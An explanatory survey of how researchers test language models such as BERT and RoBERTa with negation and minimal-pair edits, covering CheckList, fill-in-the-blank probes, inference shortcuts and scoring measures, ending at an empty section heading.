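# Negation and counterfactual edits as tests of language models

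## What is tested when "not" is added to a sentence?

A language model is a program that predicts words, and chat assistants use one to produce their replies. Researchers can test a model by making a small change to a sentence, with a known effect on its meaning, and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. The best-known change is adding "not". When "The door is open" becomes "The door is not open", the answer to "Is the door open?" should change from "yes" to "no". Researchers have run tests like this on models from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to the systems of 2026.

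Two inputs that differ by one small edit form a minimal pair. The edited input is a counterfactual, a version of the original changed so that its meaning or correct answer differs in a known way. Philosophers use the word differently, for sentences about what would have happened if the past had been different.

### How a model assigns probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. In their example the words so far are "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while "of" and "wasn't" get very little. To generate text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes a new set. Once "all" is in place, the probability of "the" rises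 to 0.77. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most common words are single tokens.)

Before there are probabilities there are raw scores, or logits, one for each candidate token. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of the word $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "bird" is 2 higher than the logit of "tree", "bird" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

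Language models also answer questions by predicting the next word. Their training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a probable continuation. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability. For a yes/no question, a tester can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. These probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, which can differ from how likely the resulting sentence is to be true.

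BERT is trained a little differently, as a masked language model. Jurafsky and Martin describe a training procedure that hides a word in the middle of a text and has the model guess it from the words on both sides. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker, so that "Lunch was delicious" loses its last word. It replaces another 10% with a random word ("Lunch was gasp") and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to the original word.

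A model trained this way is easy to test because it will fill a blank in any sentence a tester writes. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, put the blank at the end of short statements such as "A robin is a ___" and recorded the probability of each candidate word. She placed a full stop after the blank to make BERT more likely to predict a single word rather than the start of a longer phrase.

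### The logic of the test

Every test of this kind has four parts: an input, an edit with a known effect on the meaning, the change a correct reader would make in response, and the change the model makes. The tester compares the last two. If the edit did not have the effect the tester supposed, the comparison shows nothing about the model, however carefully the tester measured the outputs. The question of validity is whether the edited sentence has the meaning or answer that the test assumes.

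The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. Suppose a programmer wants to check a flight-search site but has no list of all the flights in the world. She can run a search, run it again with "direct flights only" ticked, and expect the second list to be no longer than the first. If it is longer, she knows there is an error without knowing the right answer to either search. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) likewise describes the test as checking a relation between two outputs, without establishing whether either is correct.

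In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this to language processing in a method they named CheckList. They argued that accuracy on standard benchmarks overestimates how well a model generalises and reveals little about where it fails. In CheckList, the tester therefore fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and tolerance of typing errors, and whose columns are types of test. Two of the test types use edits.

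An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues ran tweets addressed to airlines through commercial programs that rate the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral, then replaced one place name with another, for example "Cuba" with "Canada". Where someone wants to fly doesn't affect whether the tweet is friendly, so a changed rating is an error. Google's service failed on 20.8% of these pairs, even though the team counted a failure only when the rating changed and the probability also moved by more than 0.1.

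A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction. The team added "You are lame." to the end of the tweets and required that the sentiment not become more positive. Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The expected result can also be a specific new answer. For example, "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but they should no longer be labeled duplicates when "Turkey" replaces "England" in the second question.

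A correct model should give the same answer after a meaning-preserving edit and a different answer after a meaning-changing one, so an unchanged answer is an error in the second case. CheckList's directional tests are somewhat broader because they allow some answers to stay the same. For example, adding an insult to a tweet may leave its score unchanged if the tweet was already as hostile as the scale allows.

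A tester needs both edits that preserve a sentence's meaning and edits that change it. A program that labeled every tweet "negative" would pass every invariance test, and a program that reversed its answer after any edit would pass every test with a meaning-changing edit and two possible answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with a third type of test, the minimum functionality test, which uses a batch of simple sentences with known labels instead of pairs. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, and Google's service mislabelled 76.4% of them. In the grid for that service, the team marked both paired types of test as not applicable to negation. One likely reason is that no general rule determines how "not" affects a sentence's sentiment. For example, "That is a private aircraft" and "This aircraft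 is not private" are both neutral, although they make opposite claims. Whether adding "not" counts as a meaning-changing edit for a test therefore depends on what the tester asks about the sentence.

These neutral sentences also show why the unedited version matters. A version of BERT trained for sentiment failed on 98.4% of the negated neutral sentences, but this is weak evidence of a problem with "not" because it also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation. It failed on those because its training data contained only positive and negative labels. The results for Microsoft's service are better evidence of a problem with negation, because it made no errors on the plain neutral sentences and failed on 40.4% of the negated ones.

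### Cue, scope and two kinds of opposition

Linguists call the word or word part that expresses negation the cue. In "The door is not open", the cue is "not". English has many other cues, including "never" and the "un-" in "unwise".

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it applies to. Finding it is hard enough that Morante and Blanco (2012), in *SEM 2012 Shared Task*, ran a competition for programs that do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives the example "You can not go". If the negation covers only "go", the speaker is allowing the listener not to go, but if it covers the whole sentence, as in "You cannot go", the speaker is forbidding the listener to go. Some sentences are ambiguous, such as "Everybody didn't leave", which may mean that nobody left or that somebody stayed. A test pair built on such a sentence has no single correct answer.

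The two main kinds of opposed statements are contradictories and contraries. Two statements are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". Contrary statements cannot both be true, but they can both be false, as "He is happy" and "He is sad" are when the man is bored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction to Aristotle, who also observed that the two members of a standard contradictory pair are identical except for the negative particle. This observation is the logical basis of the test, because it means that inserting one word can turn a statement into its contradictory, with no third possibility.

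Aristotle's rule that adding "not" reverses a statement's truth holds for statements about a single thing, but he had to restate it for statements with words like "every" and "some". For example, "Some Greeks are bald" and "Some Greeks aren't bald" are both true. If we inserted "not" into thousands of sentences and assumed the truth reversed each time, we would be wrong about sentences of this form whenever some members of the group have the property and others don't.

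Confusing contraries with contradictories causes similar problems. CheckList includes question pairs such as "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?", which the model should label as duplicates. BERT failed on 81.6% of them. But "positive" and "negative" are contraries when they describe people, since plenty of people are neither. A strict reader could therefore defend the answer "not duplicates". Elsewhere, CheckList does allow for cases that are neither positive nor negative. The expected sentiment for "The food is not poor" is "positive or neutral", because food that is not poor may still be unremarkable.

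### Two answers or thousands

The door example works because the question "Is the door open?" has only two answers, and "The door is not open" rules out "yes." A reader who knows what "not" means can only answer "no."

"A robin is a ___" can be truthfully completed with "bird" and a few other words, while "A robin is not a ___" excludes those few and allows "tree", "hammer", "dentist" and thousands more. Ettinger called the negated contexts "highly unconstraining". Because they have no single right answer, she compared the probabilities BERT gave to two chosen words, one that made the sentence true and one that made it false, rather than scoring whether BERT found the right word. BERT gave the higher probability to the false completion every time.

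The most probable word is a poor guide here because a model can rank a false completion first while giving almost all of its probability to true ones. Suppose that 5,000 nouns could fill the blank grammatically, and that 10 of them, including "bird", would make the negated sentence false. If a model assigns 1% to "bird" and spreads the other 99% evenly over the 4,990 nouns that would make the sentence true, each of those nouns gets about 0.02%. "Bird" is then about fifty times as probable as any of them, although a word drawn from the model's distribution would complete the sentence truthfully 99% of the time.

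Negative statements usually carry less information than affirmative ones. For example, "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything about Paris open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on negation explains that speakers mostly use negative statements to deny something that another person has said or might think. "The whale is not a fish" corrects a natural mistake, and people process it more easily than "The whale is not a bird", which is equally true. Hardly anyone has had reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so a language model's training text will contain few such sentences. If the model gives "tree" a low probability after "A robin is not a", that may reflect this scarcity as much as any failure to process the word "not".

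Negation attracted testers because few other edits separate word association from meaning so easily. A simple program can add "not" to thousands of sentences. In formal logic, negation swaps true and false, so testers don't need an expert to decide the correct response to a well-chosen pair. Nearly all the other words stay the same. A model picks up much of its knowledge from which words occur together, and "robin" and "bird" appear together in both "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird." If a model's output depends mainly on that association, it should barely change when "not" is added.

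Whether a language model's answer changes or stays the same when "not" is added to a sentence, the result has several possible explanations. An unchanged answer may mean that the model ignores "not", that its probabilities moved in the right direction but not far enough, or that the correct answer was the same for both sentences. A changed answer may mean that the model handles negation, but a model that had merely learned to say "no" whenever "not" appears would also produce it, and so might one whose answers shift after any edit. When a set of commercial programs passed some simple tests for social bias, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that passing did not show that the programs were fair, only that they were not unfair enough to fail. Negation tests need the same care, whether or not the answer changes.

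## What did the first negation tests find, and were they fair?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published two sets of results about negation that seem to conflict. When models filled in a blank, adding "not" to the sentence often barely changed the words they ranked first. When models judged how two sentences were related, a single "not" could lead them to answer that the sentences contradicted each other, whether or not they did. Both results exposed real faults, but critics objected that the fill-in-the-blank tests used too few sentences and that hardly anyone would say them.

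### From brain responses to BERT

The robin sentences that Ettinger gave BERT come from a 1983 experiment on people by Fischler and colleagues. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters a word and is stronger when the word is unexpected. After "A robin is a", people expected "bird" more than "tree", which matches the truth. They still expected "bird" more after "A robin is not a", even though it makes the sentence false.

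Readers with more time don't make this mistake. Psychologists also use the cloze test, in which people complete a sentence without time pressure. Ettinger picked experiments in which the N400 did not reflect information that people use in the cloze test. She expected such sentences to be hard for language models, though she did not claim that BERT works like a brain.

Ettinger took 18 subject nouns and 9 categories from Fischler's lists. Each subject appears in one affirmative and one negated sentence, and each sentence has a true and a false completion, which makes 72 items. Because she compared the two completions of the same sentence, each percentage for these simple items is based on only 18 comparisons. She also used 16 sentence frames from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who had designed some to sound natural and others less so. One natural frame is "Most smokers find that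 quitting is (not) very (difficult/easy)". A less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very (good/bad)". If the 16 frames divide evenly, each percentage for them is based on 8 comparisons, which is consistent with the scores all being multiples of one eighth.

| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base prefers the true word | BERT-large prefers the true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 | 100% | 100% |
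| Simple, negated | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | 8 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negated | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negated | 8 | 0% | 0% |

The two versions of Ettinger's paper count the same test set differently, so the larger number in the later version doesn't mean more evidence. The 2019 preprint calls the set NEG-88, for 72 simple items plus 16 natural and less natural ones. The version published in 2020 calls it NEG-136, for 72 plus 64. The preprint counted each of the 16 frames once, while the published paper counted all four combinations of frame and completion, as both versions did for the simple sentences. The percentages are identical in both versions.

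Chance can't explain the result for the simple negated sentences. A model that chose between the two words at random would pick the false one all 18 times in about one of every 262,000 attempts. But BERT's 0% accuracy doesn't show whether "not" changed its probabilities at all.

BERT did respond to other small words in the same sentences. After "A hammer is a", the first choices of BERT-large, the bigger of the two versions, were "hammer" and "tool". After both "A hammer is an" and "A hammer is not an", they were "object" and "instrument". The article is very useful for predicting the next word because it rules out every word that begins with the wrong kind of sound, whereas "not" rules out very little.

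The results on the natural sentences are harder to interpret. BERT did better on them with the negation than without it, which would be strange if the score measured understanding of "not". Ettinger suggested that BERT had probably seen more statements of this type in its training text. A simpler explanation may be that "isn't very" usually comes before a favourable word, as in "isn't very good". A model that had learned only this pattern would correctly choose "easy" for the smokers and wrongly choose "good" for the vitamins. Eight sentences of each kind are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

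### A larger test with facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test at about the same time. They started from LAMA, a collection of facts with one word blanked out, and inserted a negation into each, as in "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___", which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. The wording varied much less than that number suggests, because 39,566 of the sentences came from 44 templates such as "X was born in Y". They tested two sizes of BERT and three models of older or different design.

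They measured how often a model's first-ranked word was the same for the original and the negated sentence. They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of predictions. This correlation is 100% when the lists are in the same order and near zero when their orders are unrelated. They assumed that the correct answers to the two sentences should not overlap, so they took high values on either measure as a failure to understand negation. The correlation was above 85% in most cases.

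The correlation is weak evidence, however, because a perfect model could score very high on it. "Einstein was not born in ___" excludes one town and leaves all the others as good as before. Suppose a model ranks $N$ words and, when "not" appears, moves the one forbidden word from first place to last while keeping the rest in order. The forbidden word moves $N-1$ places and each of the other $N-1$ words moves one place, so

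$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\left[(N-1)^2 + (N-1)\right]}{N(N^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6}{N+1}$$

With 20,000 words, the correlation is 99.97%, although the model has done exactly what it should.

A reviewer raised a similar doubt, and Kassner and Schütze responded with a control. They compared BERT's rankings for two facts of the same type with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. On all but two of the subsets, these rankings differed more than those for a sentence and its negation. But they should differ more, since a new person may make a different town the best answer and change how plausible many others are.

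The first-ranked words are more informative, and they don't support a blanket claim that BERT ignored negation. BERT-large kept the same first word in at most 54.2% of pairs in any subset. The share was 31.3% for common-sense facts and 20.1% for birthplaces. A version of ELMo, an older model, kept its first word in as many as 89.4% of pairs. Kassner and Schütze noted that BERT handled negation best. But a new first word isn't necessarily correct. For birth dates, BERT-large's first word almost always changed, but its predictions were often nonsense.

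The tests' most convincing evidence is a set of examples with probabilities. BERT-large gave "fly" about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot". "Plato" rose from about 22% after "Platonism is named after" to about 79% after "Platonism is not named after". In both negated sentences the false word got most of the probability, so the large number of true alternatives can't explain the error. These examples were selected, and BERT got others right, such as completing "Lexus is not owned by" with "Ferrari".

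Word association explains many of the errors. When Kassner and Schütze put the word "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ___", BERT-large's prediction changed from "fly" to "talk". A person would ignore the stray word and pay attention to a "not", but BERT's predictions often changed with the stray word and stayed the same when "not" was added.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text for the models to learn from. To test this, they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", so that anything described as "good" was also "not bad". For 30% of the subjects, the training text included only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and they tested BERT on the missing kind. BERT filled in about 90% of the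 training sentences correctly, but only about 20% of the missing ones. So rarity can't be the whole explanation, at least in this small language. But when they trained the model further to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100% on sentences it hadn't seen. BERT could learn negation when its training rewarded it, but word prediction alone provided little such reward.

### Would a bigger set change the result?

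Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, argued that Ettinger's 18 pairs were too few to support conclusions. They built two larger sets of the same kind, one of 770 pairs made from a template and published lists of categories, and one of 750 pairs that GPT-3 generated and the team cleaned by hand. They then tested 22 models.

BERT's success on affirmative sentences held up worst. On the original set, BERT-base's top five words always included the right category. On the two larger new sets, they did so for only 58.4% and 55.3% of sentences. Part of the decline occurs because even affirmative sentences can have several reasonable completions. When people completed a sample of 100 sentences from each new set, they gave the expected word 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the other.

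For negation, Shivagunde and colleagues reported better results. BERT-base's "sensitivity" rose from 16.7% on the original set to 53.5% and 35.9% on the new ones, and they suggested that the original set's small size had skewed earlier findings. But they defined sensitivity as the share of pairs in which the first-ranked word changed when "not" was added, whereas Ettinger compared a true and a false word. In one of Ettinger's examples, BERT-large completed "A robin is a" with "bird" and "A robin is not a" with "robin". Shivagunde and colleagues' measure counts this pair as a success because the first-ranked word changed, although "A robin is not a robin" is a contradiction. Their figures show that "not" often had some effect on BERT, but they don't overturn Ettinger's 0%.

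Their criticism of the sample size also needs some care. They calculated the statistical power of each set, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. The original set had a power of 0.01, but this was for telling the two best models apart on affirmative sentences, where several models had perfect scores. It doesn't apply to a contrast as large as 18 out of 18 against 0 out of 18. More sentences didn't always help, since the template set had a power of only 0.04 with 770 pairs. The main weakness of the original set is that it uses 18 nouns in a single sentence pattern, which is a poor guide to how BERT handles "not" in the rest of English.

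### Letting the context rule a word out

Adding more robin sentences to a test does not solve the problem that hardly anyone says such sentences. This was Gubelmann and Handschuh's main objection in *Context Matters* (2022). They pointed out that someone looking at ostriches might say "Birds cannot fly", and so might a character in a novel or someone writing a multiple-choice exam. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but it is hard to think of an occasion for saying it. For a program that predicts what people write, "fly" could therefore be a reasonable way to complete "Birds cannot". Gubelmann and Handschuh hypothesised that models fail to work out the situation in which someone is speaking, and that testers had mistaken this for a failure to understand negation.

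They solved this by describing the situation in the test itself, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". Almost any verb would fit, but "sail" contradicts the first sentence. The model needs no knowledge about birds or Jessica, and one answer is clearly wrong.

Gubelmann and Handschuh also chose the forbidden verb to suit each model. They first recorded the model's predictions for a sentence without negation, such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with the same basic design, ranked "draw" first, with a probability of 0.21. They then told the model that Jessica doesn't like to draw and checked whether it still predicted "draw". In other versions they used the verb ranked around 50th, 100th or 200th, which the model was less likely to predict even without the negation. For comparison, they wrote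 affirmative versions where repeating the verb makes sense, saying that a person tries to do something as often as possible and continuing with "So, she really does like to ___". Several models repeated the verb less often after the negated context than after the affirmative one, and Gubelmann and Handschuh drew a much more optimistic conclusion than earlier studies had.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found that words other than "not" accounted for much of the difference. The affirmative and negated versions differed by more than the negation, as in "tries to sail as often as possible" and "doesn't like to sail". Small additions to the second sentence also had large effects. BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb in 3.3% of negated cases when the second sentence was "She likes to ___", and in 96.3% when it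 was "She really does like to ___".

The scoring was also flawed. Given the context that Maria is a doctor who tries to "pad" as often as possible, one model predicted that she likes to "teach". When the context was negated, it predicted "follow", and the test counted this as a success because the model hadn't repeated "pad". But it hadn't repeated "pad" in the affirmative case either, so avoiding the word after "doesn't" is no evidence that it had processed the negation.

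Kletz and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. They began with affirmative texts such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" and kept only those where the model's top prediction repeated the verb, here "smoke", so every model started from 100% repetition. They then made one change at a time and counted how often the repetition disappeared. It should disappear when "not" is added to only one sentence, but remain reasonable when "not" is added to both, since someone who doesn't like to smoke isn't happy to smoke. They also tried adding "very" before "happy" to see how easily any extra word would change the prediction.

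| Change to the text | Should the repeated verb disappear? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the second sentence | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "not" in the first sentence | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "not" in both sentences | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "very" in the second sentence | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

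BERT-base changed its answer far more often for "very" than for "not". BERT-large's rates were nearly the same, at 44.7% for "not" (first row) and 42.9% for "very". Without the "very" control, a tester would have mistaken BERT-large's sensitivity to added words for a partial grasp of negation.

RoBERTa-large did best, and it also passed a check that its response to negation should depend on whom the sentence is about. When Kletz and colleagues used a different person's name in the second sentence, so that the first sentence gave no information about her, a single "not" removed the repetition in at most 12.1% of cases. When they repeated the first person's name, it did so in 28.9% or 64.1% of cases, depending on the position of "not". In the main test, however, the model ranked the forbidden verb first in 17.2% of cases with "not" in the first sentence and 35.3% with "not" in the second. It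 also stopped repeating the verb in 43.5% of cases with two negations, well above its rate for "very", so part of its success may come from avoiding repetition whenever "not" is nearby.

The stricter test also has a weakness, because liking to smoke and being happy to smoke are close in meaning but not identical. A man who doesn't like to smoke might be happy to do it once for a part in a film. Kletz and colleagues regard the repeated verb as impossible after a single "not", but "very unlikely" would be more accurate. Gubelmann and Handschuh's version, which repeats the verb "like", has a stricter contradiction but a looser comparison. The four models were also tested on different sets of texts, because each set included only those in which that model had repeated the verb at the start.

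These tests support a narrower version of the original finding. BERT's predictions often ignored "not", and giving the model context didn't remove the problem. But not every model of the period had this problem.

### When "not" became a sign of contradiction

The opposite fault appeared in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. After a model has learned to predict words, researchers train it further on many thousands of labeled pairs, and it learns whatever helps it choose the label.

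Gururangan and colleagues (2018) and Poliak and colleagues (2018), among others, found that a negation word in an example was a strong sign that its label was "contradiction". This is probably because paid workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the labels, and one of the easiest ways to contradict a sentence is to put "not" in it. The word "not" was of little use in BERT's original task of guessing missing words, but it was very useful in this task, as a clue to the label rather than for its meaning.

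A model that relies on this clue can do well on a negation test. For example, a program could answer "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation word and "entailment" otherwise. If the premise and hypothesis are both "The door is open", it correctly answers "entailment". If the hypothesis is changed to "The door is not open", it correctly switches to "contradiction". But it would wrongly answer "contradiction" if both sentences said that the door is not open, because it only checks for a negation word and ignores how the sentences are related.

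To catch a model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction, a tester needs negations that don't affect the label. Naik and colleagues (2018) added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. The addition is always true, so no label should change, but such a model should predict "contradiction" too often. Accuracy fell, but the models mostly switched to "neutral". Besides adding "not", the edit reduced the share of words that the two sentences had in common. Naik and colleagues suspected that this caused the switch, because the models had learned that pairs with few shared words tend to be neutral.

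In 2020, Hossain and colleagues found that a model could ignore negation in many inference datasets and lose little accuracy. A high score on those datasets was therefore weak evidence of how well a model handled "not". The researchers wrote new examples by negating the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and models did worse on these than on the negated examples already in the data.

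Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues combined the two approaches in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* (2021). They took existing examples in five languages, removed a negation, repaired the grammar and had people relabel the results. Some of these edits change the correct label. "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts "My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet!", but without "not" the pair is neutral. Other edits don't change the label. In one example, it follows that some rabbis saw some signs whether or not the signs impressed them. In English, 69.4% of the edits changed the label.

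They threw out edits that left a sentence absurd, such as "My friend is deaf, so he can listen to music". To check whether the edits had made sentences less natural, which was the weakness of the robin test, they compared the average probability a model gave to the words of the original and edited sentences. In English, it was 0.36 before the edit and 0.37 after.

They tested multilingual BERT, trained on English inference examples. Among the pairs whose original it had labeled correctly, they counted how often it also labeled the edited version correctly. They did the same with the examples of Hossain and colleagues, where the edit adds "not" instead of removing a negation. The table gives the English results for edits that change the label. For removal, it covers only pairs with no other negation left.

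| Correct label before and after the edit | Removing a negation | Adding "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, then entailment | 71.5% | 33.9% |
| Contradiction, then neutral | 54.5% | 27.1% |
| Neutral, then contradiction | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Entailment, then contradiction | 65.0% | 84.7% |

The right-hand column is what we would expect from a model that associates "not" with contradiction. When the added word turned an entailment into a contradiction, the model gave the new label 84.7% of the time. When it turned a contradiction into an entailment, the model gave the new label only 33.9% of the time. A tester who used only the first kind of pair would have reported that the model handled negation well. The left-hand column is less reliable because some of its figures come from very few pairs. The 42.9%, for example, is probably three out of seven or a small multiple of that.

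The model also made errors when the removed negation didn't affect the correct label. After Hartmann and colleagues removed such a negation from English pairs, the model kept the correct label in 84.6% of entailments, 80.3% of neutral pairs and 85.3% of contradictions. Most of the errors on neutral pairs were switches to "contradiction", which is surprising because the edit had removed a negation. This seems to have happened because about 29% of the edited pairs across the five languages originally had a negation in both sentences. Removing one left a negation in only one sentence, and earlier work by McCoy and Linzen had found that models treat this mismatch as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow. When Hartmann and colleagues excluded these pairs, the model made more mistakes on contradictions, because it could no longer use the mismatch to get them right.

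## How should a model's response to "not" be measured?

On the same simple negated sentences, BERT-base scored 0% by Ettinger's measure and 16.7% by that of Shivagunde and colleagues. A claim that a model handles or ignores negation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its responses were scored.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

A model can get a negated sentence wrong even though "not" moved its preference in the right direction. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy and this shift in preference separately. Each entry in its test has an affirmative prompt $P_+$ with one correct answer $y_+$, and a negated prompt $P_-$ with one correct answer $y_-$. In one entry, the answer to "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the answer to "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is "dog".

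They took the model's logits for the two answers at the point where it would predict the next word, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b)$$

Here $\ell_P(a)$ is the logit of answer $a$ after prompt $P$. If the difference is positive, the model prefers $a$ to $b$, and $e^{\Delta}$ gives the odds. With $N$ entries, and with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the three measures are

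$$\text{positive accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta(P_+; y_+, y_-) > 0\right]$$

$$\text{negative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0\right]$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)\right]$$

Suppose the logit difference in favour of "dog" is −4 after the affirmative prompt and −1 after the negated one. The odds against "dog" fall from $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, to $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. If the two words being compared were the only options, the probability of "dog" would rise from 2% to 27%. The pair counts as sensitive because −1 is greater than −4, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong because −1 is below zero. A move from −4 to −3.9 would also count as sensitive, so it helps to know the average size of the shift as well as its direction.

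Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 extend the list to 162, and put each question into four templates, for a total of 648 entries. They tested six open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each. These were base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The last column of the table is the sensitivity minus the negative accuracy. This is the smallest possible share of entries in which "not" moved the preference the right way but the model still preferred the wrong answer.

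| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Right direction, wrong answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 43.8% |

These models appear to do no better than chance if a tester measures only negative accuracy, but they appear to respond to almost every "not" if the tester measures only sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models process negation internally, but that other parts of the network often override the result.

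To check that the sensitivity was not due to chance, they also tested whether "not" affected the chosen answers more than random ones. For each entry, they replaced the two answers with two random tokens and calculated how far "not" moved the logit difference, averaged over the whole dataset. They did this 500 times for each model, and the random answers never produced an average shift as large as the real ones (p < 0.002).

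However, random words are a lenient comparison, because a model has little preference between them for "not" to disturb. After the affirmative prompts, the models nearly always preferred words like "frog", so anything that weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog" would move the difference towards zero and count as sensitivity. If "not" simply erased a model's strong preferences and left it choosing at random, the model would have a negative accuracy of about 50% and a sensitivity well above 90%, much like the models in the table.

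Some other results count against this explanation. Disabling part of the later layers raised negative accuracy in all six models, which suggests that information about the negation was still present in them. To test whether a score near 50% reflects guessing or a systematic pull towards the affirmative answer, Zhou and colleagues also examined versions of OLMo-2 saved during its training. Negative accuracy dropped sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. Guessing doesn't explain the drop, but this pattern would occur if the model learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to override that association.

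A single pair of answers may also be a poor sample of what the model would say. The team therefore repeated the test with several answers of each kind and averaged their logits. Negative accuracy rose to between 52.8% and 64.2%, and sensitivity to between 97.1% and 98.9%. This makes the result less dependent on "dog" in particular, but averaging doesn't add up the probabilities of all the animals that aren't amphibians. As with the robin sentences, a model can prefer "frog" to each of them and still complete the sentence truthfully most of the time. To measure that, a tester would have to sum over the set $T$ of true completions:

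$$p(\text{true} \mid P_-) = \sum_{w \in T} p(w \mid P_-)$$

With so many true completions, listing everything in $T$ is close to impossible.

### The trouble with tracking one word

It may seem simpler to follow a single word and see how much its probability changes. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, did this with 12,000 pairs of sentences and GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Their Negation Effect Score compares the log-probability of a target word $t$ after an affirmative beginning $a$ and a negated beginning $n$:

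$$\text{NES} = \log p(t \mid a) - \log p(t \mid n)$$

By the softmax formula, each log-probability is the word's logit minus $\log Z$, where $Z = \sum_v e^{\ell(v)}$ runs over the whole vocabulary. So

$$\text{NES} = \left[\ell_a(t) - \ell_n(t)\right] - \left[\log Z_a - \log Z_n\right]$$

The second bracket depends on every other word, including many irrelevant to the test. After "The capital of France is not", words such as "a", "only" and "in" become more likely, which leaves less probability for all the cities. Suppose "Paris" falls from 40% to 10% and "London" from 0.4% to 0.1%. The model's preference between the two cities hasn't changed, because "Paris" is still 100 times as probable as "London". But the score for "Paris" is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, which looks like a strong response to "not". When a tester compares two words after the same prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did, $Z$ cancels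 out.

The failure rate can't be interpreted without knowing whether the negation should make the target word more or less likely. Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure, which makes sense if the target word fits the negated sentence better than the original. But in the "Paris" example, a correct model should make the word less likely after "not", which gives a positive score.

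### Changed answers

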